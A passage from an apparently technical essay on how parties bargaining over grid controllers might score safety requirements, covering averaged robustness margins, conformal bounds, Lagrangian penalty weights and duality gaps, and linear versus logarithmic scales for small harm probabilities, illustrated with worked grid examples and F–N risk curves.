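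The guarantee against disturbances weakens too. Mehdipour and colleagues write that a disturbance no larger than a positive score leaves the requirement satisfied. This is true for "eventually", because an average is never larger than the maximum, but false for "always". The averaged score of 0.115 corresponds to 11.5 degrees, but an error of 5 degrees in the hottest reading can break the limit.

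They tested their score on a simulated robot that had to visit two regions in turn, adding random noise to its controls. The robot failed in 58 per cent of runs when its controls maximised the smooth approximation, and in 41 per cent when they maximised the averaged score. The averaged score rewarded staying longer in each region, so noise at one moment mattered less. Both parts of the task were "eventually" requirements, so the result is weak evidence about a safety rule such as "always below 90 degrees".

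With averaging, repeating a condition also changes the score. If two conditions have normalised margins of 0.1 and 0.5, their joint score is about 0.28. Stating the first condition twice lowers it to 0.22, whereas the minimum is 0.1 either way. A redundant clause could therefore help or hurt a party that bargains with averaged margins.

Varnai and Dimarogonas prove that no score for "and" can be smooth everywhere, have the correct sign, and give two equal margins their common value. If one margin is 0 and the other is positive, the score must be 0, since any small decrease in the first margin would turn a pass into a fail. So when both margins are 0, raising either one alone leaves the score at 0. If the score is also smooth, raising both together by a tiny amount ε must leave it at 0 to a first approximation, but it should equal ε. The ordinary minimum has the other two properties but is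 not smooth, which matters to an optimiser and hardly at all to parties choosing from a short list. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes the minimum and maximum as the most common choice in testing and monitoring.

Other variants also aim at better control. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) average margins over time, which turns the controller's problem into a convex quadratic program if the formula has no "or". Once a line has reached 89 degrees, its ordinary margin for the year cannot exceed 1, so a controller that maximises that margin gains nothing by keeping the line cooler afterwards. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) therefore scores only the rest of the run, and its controllers did better than those that maximised the ordinary margin. An operator can train a controller with any of these scores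 and let the parties bargain with a different one.

### Attaching probabilities to margins

The more probability lies near the boundary, the more sensitive a policy's satisfaction probability is to errors in the model, even if one run has a large margin. Suppose the model predicts that the line peaks at 70 degrees in 90 per cent of years and at 89.9 in the rest. The predicted satisfaction probability is 1, but if the model underestimates temperatures by 0.2 degrees, the true probability is 0.9.

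Recent work also puts statistical guarantees on the margin itself. One method that *pacSTL* (2025) lists is conformal prediction, which uses a sample of earlier cases to make a guarantee about the next one. For example, an engineer simulates 999 runs and sorts their margins. If the next run comes from the same source, its margin will be at least the tenth lowest with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The parties could use that tenth-lowest margin as a utility.

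For the two policies with average margins of 9.45 and 2.0, the 99 per cent figure would almost certainly be −1 for the first and 2 for the second, which favours the safer policy. At 90 per cent the figures would be 10 and 2, which favours the riskier one. As with a probability limit, the parties would need to agree on the percentage before seeing the results. The figure also does not measure how badly the remaining runs turn out.

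Conformal methods do not always bound the margin. For each run, the classification method in *Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (2025) returns a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. A party can't tell from this set how far the run was from the limit.

*Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022), which mainly concerns traffic rules, instead requires a margin score that rises with the probability of satisfying the rule. Such a score ranks runs correctly, but a bargaining rule also depends on the size of the differences between scores. Suppose a thermometer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. If the hottest reading is 86, the chance that the line was really above 90 is about 0.09. At 80 it is about 0.0004, and at 74 it is practically zero. The first six degrees of extra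 margin reduce the risk by about 0.09 and the next six by about 0.0004, yet an ordinary margin counts both steps equally. A party that cares only about compliance should score each run by its chance of having complied. The average of these scores is the satisfaction probability, with measurement errors included.

### When a party should use a margin

An average margin is a suitable utility if the party cares about the measured quantity itself and values every unit equally. Residents whose homes get colder with every hour of an outage come close to this. If the twentieth hour is worse than the second, they can use a severity score instead. A resident whose medical device has an eight-hour battery cares only whether the outage exceeds eight hours, so the satisfaction probability is a suitable utility.

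A margin can also protect against errors that the verifier's model leaves out. The party should then estimate how large those errors could be and give no credit for margin beyond that. If the model's temperatures might be wrong by up to 6 degrees, a margin of 30 is worth no more than a margin of 6. Capping the score at 6 also makes the limit matter again, because moving the limit no longer shifts every run's score by the same amount. The cap also meets Dalrymple and colleagues' condition that such measures have an upper bound.

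The crews' requirement has no useful margin, because an injury either happens or doesn't. The crews could instead require a measured quantity, such as the wind speed during repairs, to stay below a limit. But a controller could then get a large margin by sending them out on calm nights, when they cannot see what they are doing.

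## Scoring by penalty weight

An operator usually wants more from a controller than safety, such as lower running costs. A common way to combine these goals is to subtract a penalty from the controller's performance, equal to a weight times its probability of harm. Engineers can calculate the weight from a limit on that probability, but using this weight in a bargain can lead to a much stricter agreement than the limit requires.

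### From a limit to a weight

In a constrained Markov decision process, each action earns some value and may also incur a cost, and the controller has to earn as much value as it can while keeping the expected total cost within a limit. If a run incurs a cost of 1 when it first breaks a requirement and no other cost, the expected total cost is the harm probability. Altman solves such problems with linear programs in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*. On the grid, the limit adds one constraint to the program that computes the achievable combinations.

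Lagrangian relaxation replaces the limit with a price. For a policy π with value V(π) and harm probability H(π), a limit δ and a weight λ ≥ 0, called the Lagrange multiplier, the score is

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ(H(π) − δ).

For a fixed λ, the term λδ is constant, so the best policy maximises V − λH, which is an ordinary problem with a single score. The engineer solves it and checks the policy's harm probability. If the probability is above the limit, the engineer raises λ in proportion to the excess. If it is below the limit, the engineer lowers λ, but never below zero.

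Suppose a fast controller has value 10 and harm probability 0.05, a cautious one has value 6 and harm probability 0.01, and the harm probability may not exceed 0.02. If the operator picks the fast controller with probability q and the cautious one otherwise, the harm probability is 0.01 + 0.04q and the expected value is 6 + 4q. The limit requires q to be at most 0.25, so the best permitted choice is to pick the fast controller with probability 0.25, which gives an expected value of 7.

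| Weight λ | Fast controller's score (V − λH) | Cautious controller's score | Higher score | Higher score plus 0.02λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Fast | 10 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 5.5 | Fast | 8.5 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | Tie | 7 |
| 150 | 2.5 | 4.5 | Cautious | 7.5 |

The last column gives the largest L for each weight. If a policy meets the limit, H − δ is zero or negative, so its L is at least as large as its value. Every number in the column is therefore an upper bound on the value of any such policy. The lowest bound is 7, at a weight of 100, and the mix achieves it.

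### The zero-gap theorem and the price of probability

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best permitted value. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this gap is zero if rewards are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The cautious controller satisfies Slater's condition here.

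The proof relies on the fact that the graph of the best permitted value against the limit never bends upwards. This holds because mixing the best policies for two limits gives the average of their values and meets the average of the limits. Without mixing, the result can fail. If the limit applies to the controller drawn, only the cautious one is allowed, with value 6. The lowest bound is still 7, which leaves a gap of 1.

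Paternain and colleagues work with discounted totals, whereas a yearly harm probability is an undiscounted total. For a finite grid model, linear-programming duality gives the same equality as long as some policy meets the limit. But the gap can reappear if the model is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability is known only to lie between two values, and the gap is positive unless the two values coincide. This matters for verifiers that check a policy against a set of possible behaviours, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

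When the gap is zero, the multiplier is the value gained per unit increase in the permitted probability of harm. If the limit rises from 0.02 to 0.021, the permitted chance of using the fast controller rises to 0.275 and the value to 7.1. The extra 0.001 of probability adds 0.1 units of value, or 100 units of value per unit of probability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

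This multiplier measures how much we give up to avoid harm, not how bad the harm is. If engineers raised the cautious controller's value from 6 to 9, the multiplier would fall from 100 to 25, although a blackout would be just as bad for the people affected. On the three-policy grid, suppose we minimize injuries while keeping the blackout risk at or below 0.02. The best choice is half A and half B, and the multiplier is 1.5, the value at which the utilitarian choice moved from B to A. If the limit is 0.005, the best choice mixes A and C, and the multiplier is about 2.02.

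### Why no weight selects the mix

The fast controller scores higher when the penalty weight is below 100, and the cautious one scores higher when it is above 100. At exactly 100, both controllers and every mix of them score 5, so an engineer who knows that 100 is the correct weight still doesn't know which policy to deploy.

In his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári calls the belief that the right weight is enough to solve a constrained problem the "scalarization fallacy". With a fixed weight, some deterministic policy always maximizes the weighted score. The constrained problem may need a random choice, as it does here, so a policy that maximizes the score may be the wrong one. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even whatever she does, but she has to play the same way to stop Bob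 from changing his strategy and beating her.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a patrolling robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third region that connects them. Choosing at random between the two available moves at every step gives a third of the time in each region. Suppose instead that the robot earns 1 for each step in the connecting region and a fixed weight for each step in the others, with a separate weight for each region. If both weights are below 1, the robot scores highest by spending half its time in the connecting region. If either weight is above 1, it stays forever in the region with the larger weight. If both are 1, every policy scores the same, including those that never visit one of the regions.

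These examples bear on Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with constraints. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that for a broad class of problems, including constrained ones, no reward that stays the same over time expresses the goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out the conditions on goals under which the hypothesis holds. As shown earlier, a party with a probability limit violates the independence axiom of expected utility, so it should not expect a fixed penalty to represent its preferences either.

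*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that, for long-run averages in a class of finite models, a controller with K limits needs to randomise in at most K states. With one limit, it could follow fixed rules in every state but one.

### Oscillation during training

The tie also causes trouble when a computer searches for the weight. Suppose the weight starts at 95 and changes each round by 1,000 times the difference between the current harm probability and the limit.

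| Round | Weight | Better controller | Harm probability minus limit | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | Fast | +0.03 | +30 |
| 2 | 125 | Cautious | −0.01 | −10 |
| 3 | 115 | Cautious | −0.01 | −10 |
| 4 | 105 | Cautious | −0.01 | −10 |
| 5 | 95 | Fast | +0.03 | +30 |

The cycle repeats every four rounds. On average, the harm probability is 0.02 and the value is 7, the same as for the best mix. But the search never settles on the mix, and an engineer who stops it gets one of the two controllers.

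Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose updating the weight even after deployment, so that the system keeps switching between policies. They prove that the run then meets the limits on long-run averages with probability 1 and that its value falls short of the best by a small gap, which shrinks with the step size. The weight tracks how far the system has fallen short of its limits. This suits the robot, which can measure its time in each region, much better than a single grid, where the operator sees only whether a long blackout happened. With the step size above, each year without a long blackout would lower the weight by 20, and a year with one would raise it by 980. The fast controller would run until the first long blackout, after 20 years on average, and the cautious one would then run for more than forty years.

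Szepesvári recommends updating the weight much faster than the policy. In his simulation of a one-state problem, the policy settled on the correct mix with this approach but kept swinging between the two extremes when the speeds were reversed. He notes that most papers update the policy faster, and that he had not seen a complete analysis of his own proposal.

Deep reinforcement learning adds a delay, because the policy takes time to respond to a new weight. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that the Lagrangian method often breaks the limits during training and may not suit systems that must be safe while they learn. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use control theory to explain the swings. The standard update adds up past violations, so the weight is still rising when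 the cost has begun to fall. They add terms that respond to the current violation and to how fast the cost is changing, as in an ordinary industrial controller. In one simulated robot task, this damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, estimate the disturbance caused by the changing policy and cancel it. They also tighten the limit gradually from the current cost to the intended one. They report up to 74 per cent fewer violations on standard benchmarks. The gradual tightening allows some violations early in training, which is acceptable in a simulator but hardly ever on a live grid.

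Even when the multiplier is updated automatically, the engineer still has choices to make. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) report in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the results of Lagrangian methods depend crucially on the multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five simulated environments and caps the multiplier at the largest weight up to which the system keeps more than 75 per cent of its unpenalised return. The cap is 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two. A weight that worked in one environment is therefore poor evidence about the right weight for another.

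Developers also use multipliers to train language models, with one model scoring how helpful an answer is and another scoring how harmful it is. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the multiplier during training but caps it, which limits the penalty for harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and chooses a single multiplier when the model is used.

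These methods avoid the tie because they also penalise departures from a reference model. Suppose the operator's reference is an even chance of either controller, and each unit of relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, reduces the value by one unit. The best odds of fast to cautious are then exp(4 − 0.04λ). A weight of about 127.5 now selects the 25 per cent mix, with odds of 1 to 3, but only because the operator has accepted a preference for staying near the reference.

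### The weight in a bargain

Suppose the operator bargains with residents over the two controllers and may randomize between them, using the fast one with probability q. The fallback has value 4 and harm probability 0.06. If the operator counts only value, it gains 2 + 4q and the residents gain 0.05 − 0.04q. The Nash rule maximizes the product of these gains, which gives q = 0.375 and a harm probability of 0.025.

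Suppose the operator's score includes the penalty weight of 100. The fast and cautious controllers both score 5, and the fallback scores 4 − 6, or −2. The operator gains 7 over the fallback from every mix of the two controllers, so only the residents' gain matters. The Nash rule therefore picks the cautious controller alone, which lowers the harm probability to 0.01. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule previously picked a mix with about 45 per cent fast, and it now picks the cautious controller too.

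| Operator's penalty weight | Chance of the fast controller (Nash) | Value | Harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 7.5 | 0.025 |
| 12.5 | 0.25 | 7 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.156 | 6.6 | 0.016 |
| 30 or more | 0 | 6 | 0.010 |

The penalty removes the operator's reason to prefer the fast controller. It also makes the fallback look much worse to the operator, which weakens the operator's bargaining position. A weight of 12.5, an eighth of the multiplier, would have been enough to bring the agreement to the limit of 0.02.

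This can count safety twice, depending on where the weight comes from. If a long blackout costs the operator 12.5 units in repairs and fines, that loss belongs in the operator's score. But a weight calculated from a limit that protects residents adds their interest to the operator's score, although their own utility already represents it. The weight also loses information about the limit, because the multiplier is 100 for every limit between 0.01 and 0.05. Relaxing the limit from 0.02 to 0.04 would therefore leave the agreement unchanged.

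A better method is to use the limit only to restrict the options and have the operator score value alone. With a limit of 0.02, the Nash rule then picks the 25 per cent mix. A limit of 0.04 has no effect, because the parties would agree on 0.025 anyway. A regulator might still want the penalty to protect people whom nobody represents, such as visitors. It should then set the weight according to the harm to those people, which the multiplier doesn't measure.

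### Hard requirements and tradeable ones

The main objection to penalty weights is that they make a hard requirement tradeable. Suppose a third controller has value 30 and harm probability 0.20. At a weight of 100 it scores 10, against 5 for the others, so the operator would deploy it even though its risk is ten times the limit. An engineer who recalculated the multiplier would get about 126 and a mix with only 5 per cent of the new controller. A fixed weight therefore enforces the limit only for the options the engineer considered when choosing it.

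A limit on total expected cost does not protect the system in every state, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*. For example, if nine years in ten start mild with a harm probability of 0.005 and the rest start stormy with one of 0.155, the average is 0.02, which meets a limit of 0.02 even though the stormy years far exceed it. They train a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. This makes the oscillations worse, so they add a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multipliers are still adjusting.

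One reply is to give safety strict priority over value, but the Nash rule can't use such an ordering, just as it couldn't use the preferences of the crews who would accept no injury risk for higher pay. An infinite penalty has a similar problem. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that gives a run a reward of minus infinity once its accumulated cost breaks the limit, to rule out violations almost surely. The paper itself uses a bounded penalty. If the limit were zero long blackouts, both controllers and the fallback would score minus infinity, and the operator would have no gains to bargain with.

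*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) records the cost so far in the state and applies a finite penalty to a run when that cost exceeds the limit. This gives finer control than penalising the average cost.

An exact penalty lowers the score only for harm probability above the limit, at a rate higher than the multiplier. With a rate of 150, the fast controller scores 10 − 150 × 0.03, or 5.5, the cautious one scores 6, and the 25 per cent mix scores 7, the highest of any mix. This removes the tie, so an operator choosing alone would respect the limit. The rate has to exceed the multiplier for every option on the list, which an engineer can check once the list is final. The penalty still distorts the bargain with residents, because the fallback breaks the limit and its score falls from 4 to −2. The operator's gain becomes 8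 + 4q for mixes within the limit, and the Nash rule again picks the cautious controller alone.

Defenders of weights can also answer that operators already trade safety against money, and that their past decisions reveal the rate. Suppose an operator paid 3 units for equipment that cut its harm probability from 0.06 to 0.04, then refused to pay 5 units to cut it from 0.04 to 0.02. Its weight is between 150 and 250. This is a reasonable way to estimate a weight if the operator chose freely. If the law required the equipment, the purchase reveals only the legal limit, and if the operator was short of cash, the refusal is weak evidence of how much it cares about harm. The decisions also show what the operator would pay to avoid harm to residents, which may be far less than residents would accept as compensation. But if the operator does have a weight of 150, the penalty belongs in its score.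 It then prefers the cautious controller for its own reasons, and the two parties have nothing to bargain over.

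## Very small probabilities on a linear or a logarithmic scale

Under any penalty weight, a cut in harm probability from 0.0011 to 0.001 is worth exactly as much as a cut from 0.0001 to zero. Many safety engineers would object, because the first cut removes about a tenth of the risk and the second removes all of it. They usually count in factors of ten, which means scoring a policy by the logarithm of its harm probability. If the fallback has harm probability d and a policy has harm probability p, a party's gain on this scale is log₁₀(d/p), the number of factors of ten by which the policy reduces the risk.

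### Why safety standards use factors of ten

Official limits on risk are often a power of ten apart. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests limits on the yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for risks imposed on the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

Logarithms also match the way engineers build protection. If two independent barriers each fail one time in ten, both fail one time in a hundred, so each extra barrier of this kind adds one unit to the logarithmic gain.

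A logarithmic scale also helps with probabilities that are hard to grasp. The Open University's *Communicating risk* says that most people find it hard to relate a risk such as "one in a million" to everyday experience, and suggests analogies such as 30 seconds in a year or one centimetre in 10.3 kilometres. A resident who cannot picture either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million can still understand that one is a hundred times the other, but this ratio doesn't show how much the difference is worth to the resident.

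### Frequency–severity curves

ARIA has called for proposals on how to find out which risk curves a society would accept and how to adapt them to high-stakes AI. These are usually drawn as F–N curves, also called Farmer's diagrams, which show the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes are normally logarithmic, because accidents range from one death to thousands.

A regulator can draw a limit on the same diagram. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general form as

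F(n) ≤ C / n^α,

where F(n) is the yearly probability of an accident with n or more deaths. On logarithmic axes the limit is a straight line, C sets its height, and α sets how steeply it falls.

Britain and the Netherlands have used different slopes. HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular on major chemical sites, assumes that this single point lies on a line with a slope of 1, so C is 50/5,000, or 0.01. The Dutch line for industrial sites has a C of 0.001 and a slope of 2.

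| Deaths | British line (0.01/n) | Dutch line (0.001/n²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The heights of the British and Dutch lines are not directly comparable. The British line marks the top of the tolerable range, and operators still have to reduce risks that fall below it where that is reasonably practicable. The Dutch line was a reference value that officials could exceed if they gave reasons.

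A slope of 1, which TU Delft calls risk-neutral, requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be ten times rarer. An accident that kills exactly n people and lies on the British line therefore adds n × 0.01/n = 0.01 expected deaths per year, whatever its size. A slope of 2, which TU Delft calls risk-averse, requires an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times rarer. An accident on the Dutch line adds 0.0001 expected deaths per year if it kills ten people, but only 0.000001 if it kills a thousand.

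TU Delft also relates the Dutch line to a proposed national criterion, which limits the expected number of deaths per year plus three times the standard deviation. Suppose there are 1,000 independent sites, each with a yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation of the national total is then about n√(1,000p), and for rare accidents the expected number is negligible. If the national limit is 3, n√(1,000p) can be at most 1, so p can be at most 0.001/n², which is the Dutch line. The limit of 3 is the value that makes the criterion agree with the line. TU Delft's table of activities implies a limit of 1 for an involuntary risk from a factory, which would make the line nine times stricter.

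Neither line is a reason to use a logarithmic utility for harm probability, because the slope reflects attitudes to the size of an accident rather than its probability. The axes are logarithmic so that the whole range fits on one page. A party that minimises expected deaths, which is the aim behind a slope of 1, values reductions in frequency linearly. A party that follows the Dutch slope could rank risks by frequency times n², so that one accident with 100 deaths is a hundred times as bad as 100 accidents with one death each, but it would still value reductions in frequency linearly.

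The Dutch government has moved away from F–N curves. LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for local authorities, reports that an evaluation found the curves fit poorly with how officials and citizens think about risk. The new approach maps the areas where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. It came into force on 1 January 2024 with the Dutch government's *Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2024). HSE also warns that its own criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crowd crush. Anyone adapting the curves to AI would need to justify their slope and height again.

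### Two reductions from the same fallback

Suppose a party's fallback has a harm probability of 1 in 1,000. One policy lowers it to 1 in 100,000 and another lowers it to 1 in 10 million.

| Harm probability | Linear gain | Logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (fallback) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.00099 | 2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0009999 | 4 |

When a probability falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, the part of the fall below 1 in 100,000 accounts for about 1 per cent of the total gain on a linear scale and half of it on a logarithmic scale.

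Measuring risk by lost life expectancy gives almost the same result as the linear scale. TU Delft estimates that an extra 1 in 1,000 risk of death each year shortens an average life by 1,153 days, a risk of 1 in 100,000 by 11 days, and a risk of 1 in 10 million by less than a day. The cut from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million therefore saves about 11 of the 1,153 days.

The Dutch national criterion falls between the linear and logarithmic scales. For an accident of fixed size, the standard deviation rises roughly with the square root of the probability, so the later cut accounts for about 9 per cent of the total improvement in the criterion. A party that really cares about the standard deviation has a scale that is curved but much closer to linear than to logarithmic.

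On the linear scale, the Nash rule's choice doesn't depend on each party's units, so it makes no difference whether a party's risks are all large or all tiny. The common conclusion from such figures that the rule gives too little weight to small risks is therefore mistaken. If we divide every blackout risk on the grid by 10,000, including the fallback's, the residents' gains and all the products shrink by the same factor and B still wins. A fall from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million then counts for as much as a fall from 0.10 to 0.01 did before. Under the utilitarian rule, the crews' gains would in effect decide the outcome alone, because the residents' gains would be too small to affect the sum.

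A linear scale gives little weight to further reductions once a policy has removed nearly all of the party's own risk. If the fallback had a risk of 1 in 100,000, moving to 1 in 10 million would give the party 99 per cent of the gain it could get from eliminating the risk.

### Logarithms of harm, of satisfaction and of odds

Logarithms can enter the calculation in several places, with very different effects. Taking logarithms of the parties' gains, as before, to compute the Nash choice never changes that choice.

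A party might also use the logarithm of its satisfaction probability, which is convenient because the logarithms for independent years add up to the logarithm for the whole period. But for a small harm probability p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the scale is nearly linear. Using it for both parties on the grid gives Nash products of 0.0041 for A, 0.0056 for B and 0.0023 for C. B wins, as it does on the plain scale, and the products are in almost the same proportions. An engineer who reports "log probabilities" should therefore specify whether they are logarithms of the satisfaction probability or the harm probability.

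The log-odds scale uses log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. For rare harms this is close to log p. The log-odds scale has the advantage that a party's gain is the same whether it uses the odds of harm or the odds of satisfaction, because each is the inverse of the other.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses log-odds in a guardrail for an AI system that answers questions. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold, compared with giving no answer. If the threshold allowed the odds to double, the system could raise a risk from 1 in a million to 2 in a million, or from 1 in 100 to about 2 in 100. The rule treats these increases alike, though the extra risk is about ten thousand times as large in the second case. The log-odds only set a limit here, but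 a party that used them as a utility would run into the same difficulties as with the logarithm of harm.

### The grid on the logarithmic scale

Residents' blackout risk falls from 0.10 to 0.01 under A, a factor of ten, so their gain is 1. Under C it falls by a factor of 1,000, so their gain is 3.

| Policy | Residents' gain | Crews' gain | Product | Smaller normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
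| A | 1 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.273 | 0.174 |
| C | 3 | 0.097 | 0.291 | 0.185 |

On the logarithmic scale, the Nash rule selects C and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects A, whereas both select B on the linear scale. The utilitarian rule also selects C, and the egalitarian rule still selects B. Log-odds lead to the same Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky choices as the logarithmic scale.

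The residents' scale alone causes the change. If residents use logarithms and crews use plain probability, Nash still selects C and Kalai–Smorodinsky still selects A. If only the crews use logarithms, both rules select B again. The crews' risks lie between 0.03 and 0.10, where the logarithm is much closer to linear than it is between 0.0001 and 0.10.

C's lead under the Nash rule is small. If its blackout risk were 0.00016 instead of 0.0001, its Nash product would drop to 0.271 and B would win, so an error in the grid model too small to notice could change the winner.

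### Lotteries on the logarithmic scale

A coin toss between a policy with a harm probability of 1 in 1,000 and another with 1 in 10 million has a harm probability of almost exactly 1 in 2,000. Averaging the logarithms of the two probabilities instead gives 1 in 100,000. A party that averages logarithms would therefore value the coin toss as if it were fifty times safer than it is.

This error can lead the parties to a deal that is worse than another available deal. If both parties average logarithms over lotteries, the Nash rule selects a lottery that draws C with probability 0.508 and B with probability 0.492. The table compares this lottery with one that draws A with probability 0.76 and B with probability 0.24.

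| Lottery | Blackout risk | Injury risk | Residents' average gain | Crews' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and B | 0.0148 | 0.0554 | 1.78 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 0.0148 | 0.0528 | 0.89 | 0.29 |

The lottery over A and B is no worse for the residents than the lottery over B and C, and it is safer for the crews, yet both parties' average scores for it are lower. The residents' score is about half as high for the same blackout risk. C's tiny risk gets a very high score on the logarithmic scale, and half of that score counts toward the average for the lottery over B and C, even though almost all of that lottery's risk comes from B. Averaging logarithmic scores would therefore lead the parties to reject the safer lottery.

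They can avoid this by taking the logarithm of each lottery's overall harm probability. Every party then ranks lotteries correctly. The Nash rule selects C for certain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects a lottery with about a 79 per cent chance of A and a 21 per cent chance of C. But the Nash product now has separate peaks at B and C, which can happen with any sharply curved scale, and it falls below 0.20 along the best lotteries between them.

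The logarithmic gains also no longer measure willingness to gamble. Residents who care only whether a blackout happens would give up A for a 91 per cent chance of C and a 9 per cent chance of keeping the present system. Their logarithmic gains, 3 for C and 1 for A, suggest that a one-third chance of C would be enough.

### Zero risk

On a logarithmic scale, the gain from a policy with zero risk is infinite. Statistical estimates of risk are rarely exactly zero, but a verifier reports zero when it proves that a requirement holds in every run of its model. Suppose the engineers add a fourth policy with a proven blackout risk of zero and an injury risk of 0.09. The residents' gain is infinite, so the Nash product is infinite and the Nash rule selects this policy, although the crews are worse off than under A, B or C. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also selects it, because every finite gain is zero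 as a fraction of an infinite one.

The usual repair is clipping, which replaces any probability below a chosen floor with the floor itself. The choice of floor can then decide the outcome:

- With a floor of 1 in 1,000, the residents' gain from C drops to 2 and the Nash rule selects B.
- With a floor of 1 in 10 million, their gain from the fourth policy is 6, its product is about 0.275, and the rule selects C.
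- With a floor of 1 in 100 million, that product rises to about 0.320 and the fourth policy wins.

Clipping also makes the party indifferent to any improvement below the floor, as a probability limit does. A floor based on the smallest probability that the model can support is better justified than HSE's 1 in a million, which is one person's yearly risk of death rather than the chance that anyone gets hurt. Whichever floor they use, the parties should set it before they see the list.

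Even if no policy has exactly zero risk, the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice depends on how close the safest policy comes to zero. On the original list, the rule selects A. If the engineers lowered C's blackout risk below about 4 in 10 million, the residents' largest possible gain would grow so much that A would give them too small a fraction of it, and the rule would select C instead. This improvement to C, which does not benefit the crews, would raise their injury risk from 0.06 to 0.08.

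### The case for each scale

The expected-utility argument supports the linear scale for any party that cares only whether harm happens. The linear scale also fits official practice on safety spending better. A person with a logarithmic scale who would pay £900 to cut a worker's yearly risk of death from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would pay another £900 to cut it from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million. The price per death prevented is £1 million for the larger reduction, the value that HSE used in 2001, and £1 billion for the smaller one. By contrast, HSE's withdrawn circular required operators to spend more per unit of risk removed when the risk was close to the intolerable limit, up to a suggested ten times the benefit, and less when it was already low.

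The benefit of a safety barrier to the people it protects depends on how many accidents it prevents. Defenders of a logarithmic scale can reply that each further tenfold reduction in probability takes effort, such as adding another independent barrier, and that a bargain should reward that effort. But the effort justifies counting factors of ten only when estimating costs.

Aversion to catastrophes is a stronger reason to use the logarithmic scale. Residents who fear a disaster may feel that the linear scale undervalues the last 1 per cent of their risk. They cannot correct this by declaring the disaster a thousand times worse, because multiplying their utilities by a constant does not change the Nash solution. Regulators give large accidents special treatment. The Hong Kong Planning Department adds a vertical cut-off at 1,000 deaths to its F–N diagram. The Swiss criteria for major accidents,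 *Beurteilungskriterien zur Störfallverordnung (StFV)* (Hösli, Gerber and colleagues, 2018), include separate rules for carrying chlorine by rail because a single accident could kill many people.

All of these rules depend on how many people an accident could kill, and a party can include that in its utility without using logarithms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a total grid collapse has a probability of 0.0005 under A, B and the present system but only 0.00001 under C. If residents count a collapse as equal to 1,000 long blackouts, their gain from C rises from 0.0999 to 0.5899 and the Nash rule selects C. The rule selects C whenever residents count a collapse as worse than about 300 long blackouts. The multiplier affects the result because it compares two harms to the same party. How large it should be is open to dispute. HSE's circular cites research that questioned giving extra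 weight to large accidents, and it preferred expected deaths as the measure.

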